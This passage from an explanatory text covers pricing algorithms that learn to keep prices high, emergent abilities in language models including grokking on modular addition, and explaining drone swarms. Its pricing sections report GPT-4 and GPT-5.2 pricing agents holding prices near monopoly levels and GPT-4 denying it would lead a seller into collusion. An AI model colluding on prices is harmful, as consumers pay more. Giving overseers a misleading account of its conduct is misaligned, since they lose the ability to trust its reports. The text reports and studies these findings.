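Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is the highest entry in that state's row, across all prices *a*′. The discount factor δ, usually 0.95, sets how much the next period's profit counts today. The learning rate α, usually 0.15, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Suppose an entry is 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the highest entry in the new row is 5.20. The bracket is then 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, and the entry rises to 5.036. The other seller affects the calculation only through its prices and their effect on profit.

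A program must also try prices that look bad, because it can learn their value only by charging them. In period *t* it picks a price at random with probability e^(−β*t*), and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. With β at 0.000004, the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, the choice is random about 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. A run ends when both programs' preferred prices in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which usually takes between 400,000 and several million periods.

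### How high the profits went

Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller at the end of the run, πᴺ is the profit per seller when both charge the competitive price, and πᴹ is the profit per seller when both charge the monopoly price. The profit gain Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In this market πᴺ is about 0.223 per period and πᴹ is about 0.338. Δ averaged 0.85, so each seller earned about 0.32 per period.

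Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, Δ stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. A small part of any gain may come from the price list, which doesn't contain the exact competitive price. Two sellers who charged the next listed price above it would score about 0.12.

### The forced price cut

High profits alone don't show that the programs have learned to collude. For economists, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. Two badly trained programs might keep prices high only because they haven't learned that a lower price would be more profitable.

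Calvano and colleagues let each pair settle, then forced one program to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Afterwards both programs followed their tables again. Where both had settled on 1.78, the other program responded with a price of about 1.54 on average. In most cases, prices returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The program that had cut its price gained at first but ended up with 3–4% less profit overall, after discounting later profits. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

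This test could have refuted the claim that the programs punish price cuts, because that claim predicts how the test should turn out, whereas saying only that collusion "emerged" does not.

Two further checks support the claim. Programs without memory cannot punish a price cut, and Calvano and colleagues found that they made only modest gains. The threat of punishment also cannot deter programs that ignore the future, and when the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, Δ dropped to 0.16. They also noticed that after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering. They argue that a punishment would produce this pattern, whereas a system returning mechanically to its earlier prices would be unlikely to.

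### High prices without a strategy

The competing explanation starts from the fact that the programs explore less over time. A program may try a low price a few times early on, while its rival is still pricing at random, and record a poor result. Later it charges its preferred price nearly every time and stops updating the entry for the low price, so the poor result stays on record even if the low price would now be more profitable. When this happens to both programs, prices stay high even though neither is deterring the other from cutting them.

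*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several studies suggesting that high prices can result from how pricing programs learn, without any threat of punishment. Hansen, Misra and Pai obtained high prices from simpler programs that had no means of punishing anyone. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let short-sighted programs learn from what they would have earned at prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Abada and Lambin also traced high prices to poor exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza described how two programs that learn together make correlated errors, and how this correlation keeps prices high.

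In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker and his co-authors that the programs in the two lines of work explore differently, some mechanically and others at random. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The forced price cut therefore remains important evidence, but den Boer and co-authors have questioned that evidence. They showed that pairs of pricing rules can produce the whole pattern, including an unprofitable cut, without forming a reward-punishment scheme or even being best replies to each other.

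### Tests that separate the two accounts

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched learning off and tested the frozen tables. The pairs averaged 0.67 on an index of prices instead of profits, which again runs from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level.

| Test on the frozen programs | Expected if each program has learned to deter price cuts | Expected if nobody tests lower prices any more | Result |
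|---|---|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price for one period | The other cuts too, then both return | The same can happen | Both returned in 98% of pairs |
| Force one program up to the monopoly price | The other has no undercutting to punish | The other may react as it does to a cut | The other cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Match programs from different runs | Prices stay high | Prices fall | The index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
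| Calculate the most profitable reply to the other's table | No departure pays | Some departure pays | The best reply gained 17.5% on average |

The reaction to a price rise, which Epivent and Lambin had found earlier, is not decisive evidence, because a cartel could in theory punish every departure from the agreed price, including increases. Nobody has documented human sellers doing so, however. The programs also failed to respond to a real threat. When they faced a seller scripted to keep its price high until the first price cut and then charge the competitive price forever, 77% of them undercut it within four periods.

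The return to high prices has a simpler explanation than forgiveness. Once the tables are frozen, the last pair of prices determines the next, so from any starting point the market must end in a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 starting points led to the same end, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their runs, and interpreted this as cooperation that restarts reliably after a breach.

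This explains why prices recover, but not why they first fall so far. After a forced rise, the other program cut its price to about 1.51, while prices picked at random from the list would average 1.70. The tables' starting values may be responsible. Calvano and colleagues began each table with the profits that each price would earn against a rival pricing at random, and the best reply to such a rival is a fairly low price. A program in a state it has rarely visited may still be following those early estimates, in which case the "punishment" would be left over from the start of training. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but repeating the forced cut with different starting values would test it.

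The two teams also disagree about how close the programs come to best replies. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half their runs both programs were playing a best reply at the prices they actually charged, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier calculation covered a single departure followed by a return to the old table, whereas theirs allows a program to keep departing. They too found that a one-period price cut usually did not raise profit (in 92% of pairs). They also trained their programs differently, for a fixed two million steps with regular resets. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best reply shrank from 17.5% to 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to say how large the gap is.

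The effect of the discount factor still supports Calvano and colleagues' explanation. If prices stay high only because exploration stops, short-sighted programs should get stuck at high prices too, and in the 2020 experiment they mostly did not. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept δ at 0.95 throughout, so their tests don't address this. Each account may be right about a different stage. When a program explores by cutting its price, it usually does so for one period and then goes back to its table, and such short cuts lose money. During training, it could therefore learn from the other program's reaction not to cut its price, even though a seller able to plan a longer series of cuts would profit from them.

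The trained programs' strategies are specific to the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had not trained together and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning is too slow for many real markets. At one price change an hour, a million periods would take more than a century. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market can learn collusive prices much faster, but only in some runs does this happen with each program playing a best reply to the other.

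Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, and the models can then set prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set the price for each seller in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed it in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The model received past prices and its own sales for up to 100 periods, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. Each run lasted 300 periods.

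Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. The first repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the second stated that pricing below a competitor typically sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but prices were clearly higher under the first, with profits close to a monopolist's. The second set gave GPT-4 no new information, since under either set it answered yes every time it was asked whether a lower price would sell more. A shopkeeper writing the instructions would hardly expect such small differences in wording to change the outcome this way.

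In many of the notes that mentioned a price war, the model recommended avoiding one, which suggested a reason for the high prices. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of each run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopolist's mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both tests also erased the model's other notes, so the inserted sentences may not be the only cause of the changes from the original run. But the erasure was the same in both tests, so it can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions. The effect is small, and avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

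The evidence that the models punish each other is weaker. It comes from a regression of each seller's price on both sellers' prices in the previous period. When a rival's price was 1.00 higher, a seller's next price was higher by about 0.10 under the first instructions and 0.02 under the second. This pattern fits rewards and punishments, but a seller who only follows the market would also change its price in step with its rival's.

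The result also holds for a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first instructions, and prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. Poor exploration, as in Q-learning, cannot be the cause, because these models don't fill in a table by trial and error. Nobody can yet say what in their training makes them avoid price wars.

### Petrol stations in Germany

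Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because researchers see the prices but not the programs. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such markers changed within four weeks (Clark and Ershov 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

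Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may also differ from other stations in ways that affect profits. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, assuming that a brand's head office decides for reasons unrelated to any one local market. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and otherwise did not rise. The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern, since an earlier working paper by Assad gave 9% overall and 28% for pairs of stations that both adopted. A webinar announcement by MSI (2024) gave 30% for markets of two or three stations.

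Stations with no local competitor showed no such increase, which suggests that the software did more than improve demand predictions. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this response both to punishment and to price matching. Nobody could make a station cut its price while holding everything else constant, so the study cannot distinguish whether the programs had learned to deter price cuts by threatening retaliation or had stopped testing lower prices.

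Another possibility is that the programs in Germany had a common source. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations there adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. If competing stations used the same product, a pricing rule written by the supplier could have weakened competition without any program learning to collude. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software because nobody outside the industry knows which stations share a supplier. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

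The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the size of the threat from self-learning pricing programs as disputed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most experiments involve two sellers, although theory and laboratory studies suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers.

### What a competition authority could do

An authority told only that "collusion emerged" among pricing programs doesn't know which remedy to try. If each program carries a rule that deters undercutting, the authority can look for the rule and forbid it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020) that policy should change because programs may learn collusive pricing rules without anyone's knowledge. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that respond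 to price cuts with a trigger strategy.

Such a test resembles the forced price cut, so it would also flag pairs in which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no working deterrent. Forbidding the reaction could also do harm, because sellers in a competitive market also lower their prices when a rival does, and a program barred from doing so would protect its rivals' high prices.

If prices are high because nobody tests lower ones, disrupting the programs makes more sense than searching them for threats. An authority could require firms to keep exploring, or to estimate what untried prices would have earned, which worked for the short-sighted programs that Asker and his colleagues studied. New competitors or separately retrained programs would also disrupt a pair that had settled on high prices. But programs that keep learning can settle on high prices again, as the rematched ones did, so a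 single disruption may not be enough.

If competitors used algorithms from the same supplier, a different response would be needed. Competition authorities already know of cartels coordinated by a third party, and Germany's Monopoly Commission suggested in 2018 that the law might have to cover outside firms that provide the algorithms. With language models, an authority might examine the instructions, but Fish and colleagues show that instructions that lead to high prices can look innocent. Asking the model is no safeguard either. When they asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the reply was no. A US Justice Department official warned companies in May 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

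### The five questions

The simulations do produce high prices, and both Δ and the price index describe them exactly. Calling the outcome "collusion" is riskier, because economists use the word in a sense that includes a claim about the mechanism. The rise in margins in Germany is an estimate that depends on having identified the right stations.

Simulating the update rule and the market reproduces the high prices, although no general proof shows what two Q-learning programs will learn. Proponents of the two accounts disagree about which features of the finished Q-tables keep prices high. Reproducing the prices doesn't settle this, because both sides run nearly the same programs and get the same high prices.

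The experiments show several changes that would have altered the outcome, including more sellers, less concern for the future, a new partner or different instructions to a language model. The results for longer price lists are less consistent. When the algorithms had 100 prices to choose from, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 0.70, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that their price index dropped to 0.24. The difference may partly be because the second team stopped training after a fixed number of steps, even though the algorithms had far more entries to learn.

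In the simulations, the researchers can rule out a hidden director because they wrote the programs and left no channel for messages. They need the additional interventions to tell whether deterrence or untested prices better explain the high prices. For trained Q-learning programs, the results are evidence against a full system of deterrence, but they leave open how much the reaction to price cuts mattered during learning. For the petrol stations, a common supplier remains a serious alternative to both explanations.

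The German study at least partly explains to customers why petrol costs more than it did before the software arrived. A prosecutor trying to establish whether two firms agreed on a price needs evidence about the firms, which neither account of the programs provides. A firm can find out whether its own program will keep prices high against a new competitor, but only by running it against a competing program it did not train with.

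## Abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Nobody can yet say what in GPT-4's training makes it avoid price wars, or what in training produces much of what language models can do. A language model is a network that calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until its predictions improve. Large models can translate and do arithmetic, although developers don't write rules for either.

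Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They show that on a set of arithmetic problems, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and those in Google's LaMDA family until they reached 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

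Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their definition offers no mechanism, and they acknowledged that there were few compelling explanations. They suggested that a task with many steps of reasoning may need a network with many layers, and that a larger network can store more facts. Neither idea predicts the size at which a given ability will appear.

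A model's size does not reliably predict what it can do. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Larger models can also succeed unexpectedly. GPT-3 models of every size failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and their developers suspected the design of the network or the way they had trained it. A PaLM model with 540 billion parameters later passed without the changes they had proposed.

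### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model earns a point only if all ten tokens of its answer are right. If each token is independently right with probability *p*, the model earns the point with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
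|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The chance of getting a token right rises by less than a fifth from the top row to the bottom, while the all-or-nothing score rises more than fivefold. Counting wrong tokens would show only steady improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model with *N* parameters has a loss of (*N*/*c*)^α per token, where α is negative, it gets a token right with probability exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and an answer of *L* tokens right with that probability raised to the power *L*. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

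They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. They also asked many more questions. A model that gets each of ten tokens right half the time will get about one answer in a thousand completely right, so it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

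The scores for three-digit addition rise less sharply when converted to accuracy per digit. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The last two models also differ in size by a factor of 13, so we can't tell from these figures whether the ability appeared abruptly or grew steadily between those sizes.

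More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also made an ability seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks that improved smoothly with size. They did this by counting an image as correctly reproduced only if the error was below a suitably chosen cutoff.

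This explains the shape of the curve but not why a larger model is more likely to get a digit right. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the analysis probably produced some of the reported emergent abilities, not that language models can't have them.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with the wrong first digit is useless even if the other digits are right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find the smooth score only after they have seen the jump. A smooth curve for some other quantity may also not be enough to predict whether next year's model will write working software.

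Other researchers dispute that the jumps disappear. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of texts and compared them by training loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of all sizes did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

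For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also used continuous scores, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The Brier score was already improving before the loss fell to 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75. The models may just have been getting less confident in their wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, but a smooth curve on that score doesn't by itself show that a model is gradually learning the task.

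If the amount of training text is fixed, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. When loss follows *L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size removes and α is now positive, an ability that appears below a loss of η appears in models larger than *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α). Du and colleagues derive the pattern that Wei and colleagues described, but from a loss threshold that is itself unexplained. Scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve shows a bend more than a jump. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training texts and their way of dividing them into tokens. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the broader idea of a loss threshold, reporting that small networks of nearly all the sizes tested began to recall earlier sequences at similar losses.

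Chance in training also matters. A network's parameters start as random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that differ only in those starting numbers. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, even when measured with a continuous score (the loss on the worst token in the answer). All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly. If two networks of the same size can differ this much, part of what looks like an effect of size may be luck, especially when a company has trained only one model of each size.

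*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) comes closer to identifying a mechanism. It reports that altering a small set of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another, brought out abilities before they would have appeared in training. The paper also discusses a hypothesis by Michaud and co-authors that models learn many separate skills, each abruptly, while loss falls smoothly because it averages over all of them.

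As of 2026, the dispute has narrowed but continues. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes many jumps partly to scoring or to tests that mix different tasks, and others to real transitions. It asks for "more than a name for sudden ability", namely the quantity that determines when the change happens.

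### Addition on a dial

Researchers know a good deal about what underlies a sudden jump in one small network's ability. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. This is called addition modulo 113, and it works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

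Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs began to rise, and it reached nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network's parameters and found its method. One can picture the network adding numbers by adding rotations on a set of dials, each with 113 marks. On one dial, every increase of 1 moves the pointer 14 marks.

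1. The network places both numbers on the dial. The number 50 is at mark 22, because 50 × 14 = 700, which is six full turns and 22 marks. The number 80 is at mark 103.
2. It adds the two rotations. Since 22 + 103 = 125, the pointer ends at mark 12, one full turn later.
3. It compares this position with that of every possible answer. The number 17 is also at mark 12, so it gets the highest score on this dial, which is 1.
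4. It repeats the comparison on four other dials, where an increase of 1 moves the pointer 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks, and adds up the scores.

With only one dial, the right answer would almost tie with a wrong one. On the first dial, for example, the wrong answer 25 is at mark 11, right next to 17, and scores 0.998. But on the dial with steps of 35, it is nearly opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, 25 would score about 1.4 in total and 17 would score 5.

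The dials are an analogy. The network represents the position of a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π × 14/113 for the first dial. It adds two rotations using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The score for a possible answer *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

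Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the dials' five step sizes, which they call frequencies, from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they removed only the ten directions in the last layer of neurons that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27. This is worse than guessing, because giving all 113 answers the same probability yields a loss of about 4.73.

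### Gradual progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They calculated a restricted loss, which uses only the five frequencies and shows how well these work alone. They also calculated an excluded loss on the training pairs, which uses everything else and shows how well the network can still answer those pairs without the five frequencies.

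| Passes through the training pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorising | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400: building the dials | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000: clearing out | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the second phase, the network still answers the training pairs correctly, but it increasingly gets those answers from the dials. The cause appears to be weight decay, a common training technique that continually shrinks all parameters towards zero. The dials need smaller parameters than a memorised list does, so weight decay favours them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that on new pairs, the memorised list produces noise that obscures the dials' answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumps when the list fades, after the dials are largely in place.

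The network never generalised without weight decay or a similar technique, and it took much longer to generalise with less of it. With enough training pairs, performance on new pairs improved at the same time as performance on training pairs.

The scoring objection doesn't apply here, because the loss on new pairs is a continuous measure and it also drops suddenly. But the restricted loss, which measures something different, improves gradually and shows that the method had been forming for thousands of passes before the drop.

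However, Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss only because they already knew the five frequencies from the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work on a single-layer network.

Other networks may learn the same task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and co-authors found networks that add by another algorithm, which they named "pizza", and networks that run several algorithms in parallel. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results when they varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the modulus, but perfect answers from a new network don't show which algorithm it uses.

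### What the word still adds

Calling this network's ability to add "emergent" means that no single neuron can do it and that nobody programmed the method. The account by Nanda and colleagues already includes both facts, and also shows how the parts produce the answer and what would stop them. Given that account, the word "emergent" doesn't provide any further predictions or ways to intervene.

The ability could still be emergent even though its mechanism is known. The mechanism replaces a bare appeal to emergence with an explanation based on it, and Nanda and colleagues present their work as a way of understanding emergent behaviour. The timing of the jump may also be weakly emergent, even though the method the network ends up learning is not, because as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out when a particular network will generalise is to train it.

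Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to use the word only when they have this kind of evidence. Like Rizi, they look for a coarse description that still predicts what the system does. A sudden change is not required, and a high test score is not sufficient. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
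- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new state needs a new description.
- **Compression:** the system itself uses compressed representations to work better or more cheaply.
- **Novel bases:** it finds a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
- **Generalisation:** it can use what it learned on one task for others.

The conditions are stricter for a language model than for a physical system such as water, because developers adjust every one of the model's parameters to fit a vast amount of human text. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-in" emergence. In physics, they describe "knowledge-out" emergence, where complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. If a model has learned to add from texts full of sums, there may be nothing more to say than that it learned to add. To claim more, researchers should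 describe both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it.

The modular addition network meets some of these conditions. The sines and cosines are a new internal alphabet, and five frequencies replace a list of nearly 4,000 memorised answers. The network hasn't used its method for any other task, so it fails the last condition as worded. The curves that Wei and colleagues published don't show whether a model meets any of the conditions, because they contain only the models' sizes and scores. But because only "some" of the conditions need to hold, borderline cases are open to argument.

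In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends the wider use of the word "emergence". He argues that each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic that anyone can follow, but nobody can work out from this what a large network will be able to do. The ability to recognise cats, for example, is spread across a network's parameters and belongs to the network as a whole. He attributes this to nonlinearity. If every layer only added and scaled its inputs, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could not learn complex patterns. Nonlinearity also makes networks extremely sensitive to small changes. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as starting again with entirely new random numbers.

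Havlík thinks that arguments about scoring and loss thresholds don't address emergence, because emergence concerns what happens inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues would agree that it does, but they and Havlík differ over whether someone must find a simpler internal description before calling an ability emergent, or whether it is enough for the network to be the kind of system in which such abilities arise.

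Havlík's reasons apply equally to a network that can add and one that can't. An untrained network of the same design is just as nonlinear, and its output is just as hard to predict from its neurons. Sensitivity also explains less than it seems to, since Nanda and colleagues trained their network from five different random starts and it generalised every time. Their work also shows that people can sometimes derive a nonlinear network's behaviour from its parameters. Havlík mostly describes prediction as impossible in practice, which is hard to deny for large models. But he also calls emergent phenomena "brute empirical facts", which is closer to Broad's view that there is nothing further to find.

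Modular multiplication shows why we should not conclude this too early. Networks learn it with the same delay, but earlier researchers found that it seemed to involve every frequency, and they suspected a method that was much harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they had been looking for the wrong pattern. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Analysing the network in terms of such exponents left only a few frequencies and showed that it was again adding on dials.

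The same case is a problem for Krakauer and colleagues, because a researcher who followed their advice would not have applied the word "emergence" to a network that already had a simple internal description, only because nobody had found that description yet. This seems acceptable, since researchers can still look for a description without using the word. Large language models may have no such simple description. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, who found that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph seemed to describe their model's workings faithfully.

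### The five questions

Nobody disputes that large language models can add numbers that small ones can't. But showing that this ability appeared suddenly requires testing models of closely spaced sizes on enough questions, with a continuous score. In the modular addition network, the improvement is sudden even when measured with a continuous score.

One can derive the small network's answers almost exactly from its parameters. Nobody can do this for three-digit addition in GPT-3 from the evidence that Wei and colleagues present. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the shape of the curve, but they have to assume that the model gets better at predicting each token.

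The known ways to change the outcome in large models are mostly coarse, such as more training, better data or a different scoring rule. The intervention on attention heads is more specific. In the small network, researchers can remove a single frequency or turn off weight decay and see what happens.

Other explanations of the large models' abilities remain possible. Krakauer and colleagues mention that the apparent new abilities may come from a general and predictable improvement in using the examples and instructions in a prompt. For the small network, the interventions show that it doesn't answer new pairs from memory and that it depends on the five frequencies. They can't rule out that another network uses a different algorithm.

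A developer who asks why the small network suddenly generalised, instead of improving steadily, gets a good answer, which is that the memorised list had been masking the effect of a method the network had already learned. Explaining to a customer why a chatbot got one particular sum wrong would require a similar analysis of that chatbot, and the test scores of larger and smaller models are no substitute. For a regulator who asks whether the next model will be able to write dangerous software, Wei and colleagues show only that the scores of smaller models may not be a reliable guide.

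## Explaining what a team of robots or software agents did

Understanding how one network adds numbers doesn't explain why a group of machines acted as it did. Suppose twelve drones are flying to a town to search for survivors after a hurricane, and they have to agree where to start. Eight initially choose the school and four choose the hospital. Each drone counts its own choice and those of all the drones in radio range, then adopts the majority's choice. If they were all in range of one another, all twelve would go to the school. But a tall building blocks the radio between the seven drones at the front and the five at the back.

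| Part of the swarm | Favour the school | Favour the hospital | Where they all go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 6 | 1 | School |
| Back | 2 | 3 | Hospital |

The operator sees the swarm split in two and asks why. No drone planned the split. Each drone went where most of the drones in range preferred to go, which correctly explains its course. Someone could give all twelve explanations without mentioning the building or the split.

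### What swarm experts ask

The rescue mission comes from *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, in which Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn surveyed 26 people online, each with at least a year's experience in swarm robotics. The experts read about two failures on such a mission. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on the way to its destination, and in the other it didn't find all the casualties. They wrote how they would explain each failure and what they would ask to debug it.

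| Topic | Explanations | Questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualties? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurate is the information the robots exchange? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why is this group doing this task? |
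| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | What determines the size of the swarm? |

Agreement and communication, which concern how the robots affect one another, account for 43 of the 100 explanations. One expert wanted to know which competing decisions were forming within the swarm, whether one dominated and how opinion would develop. The operator of the divided swarm needs much the same information. The failures were invented and had no true cause, so the counts show what experts think of first rather than what usually goes wrong. Most of the experts were researchers, lecturers or doctoral students, and rescue workers might ask different questions.

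The experts also described three obstacles. Reading an explanation in an emergency may delay the operator's response. Larger swarms produce much more information, most of it irrelevant to the person asking. When radio links are poor, some of the reports behind an explanation may be missing or outdated.

Filtering may help with the second obstacle. Naiseh and colleagues cite an experiment by Mualla and co-authors in which participants preferred a filtered set of explanations to getting every robot's explanations or none at all. But a filter can only select from the explanations it receives, and none of the twelve in the example mentions the building.

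### Sharing out the credit

One way to explain a team's result is to work out how much each member contributed. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, did this for programs that learn to cooperate, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game. The Shapley value of agent *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

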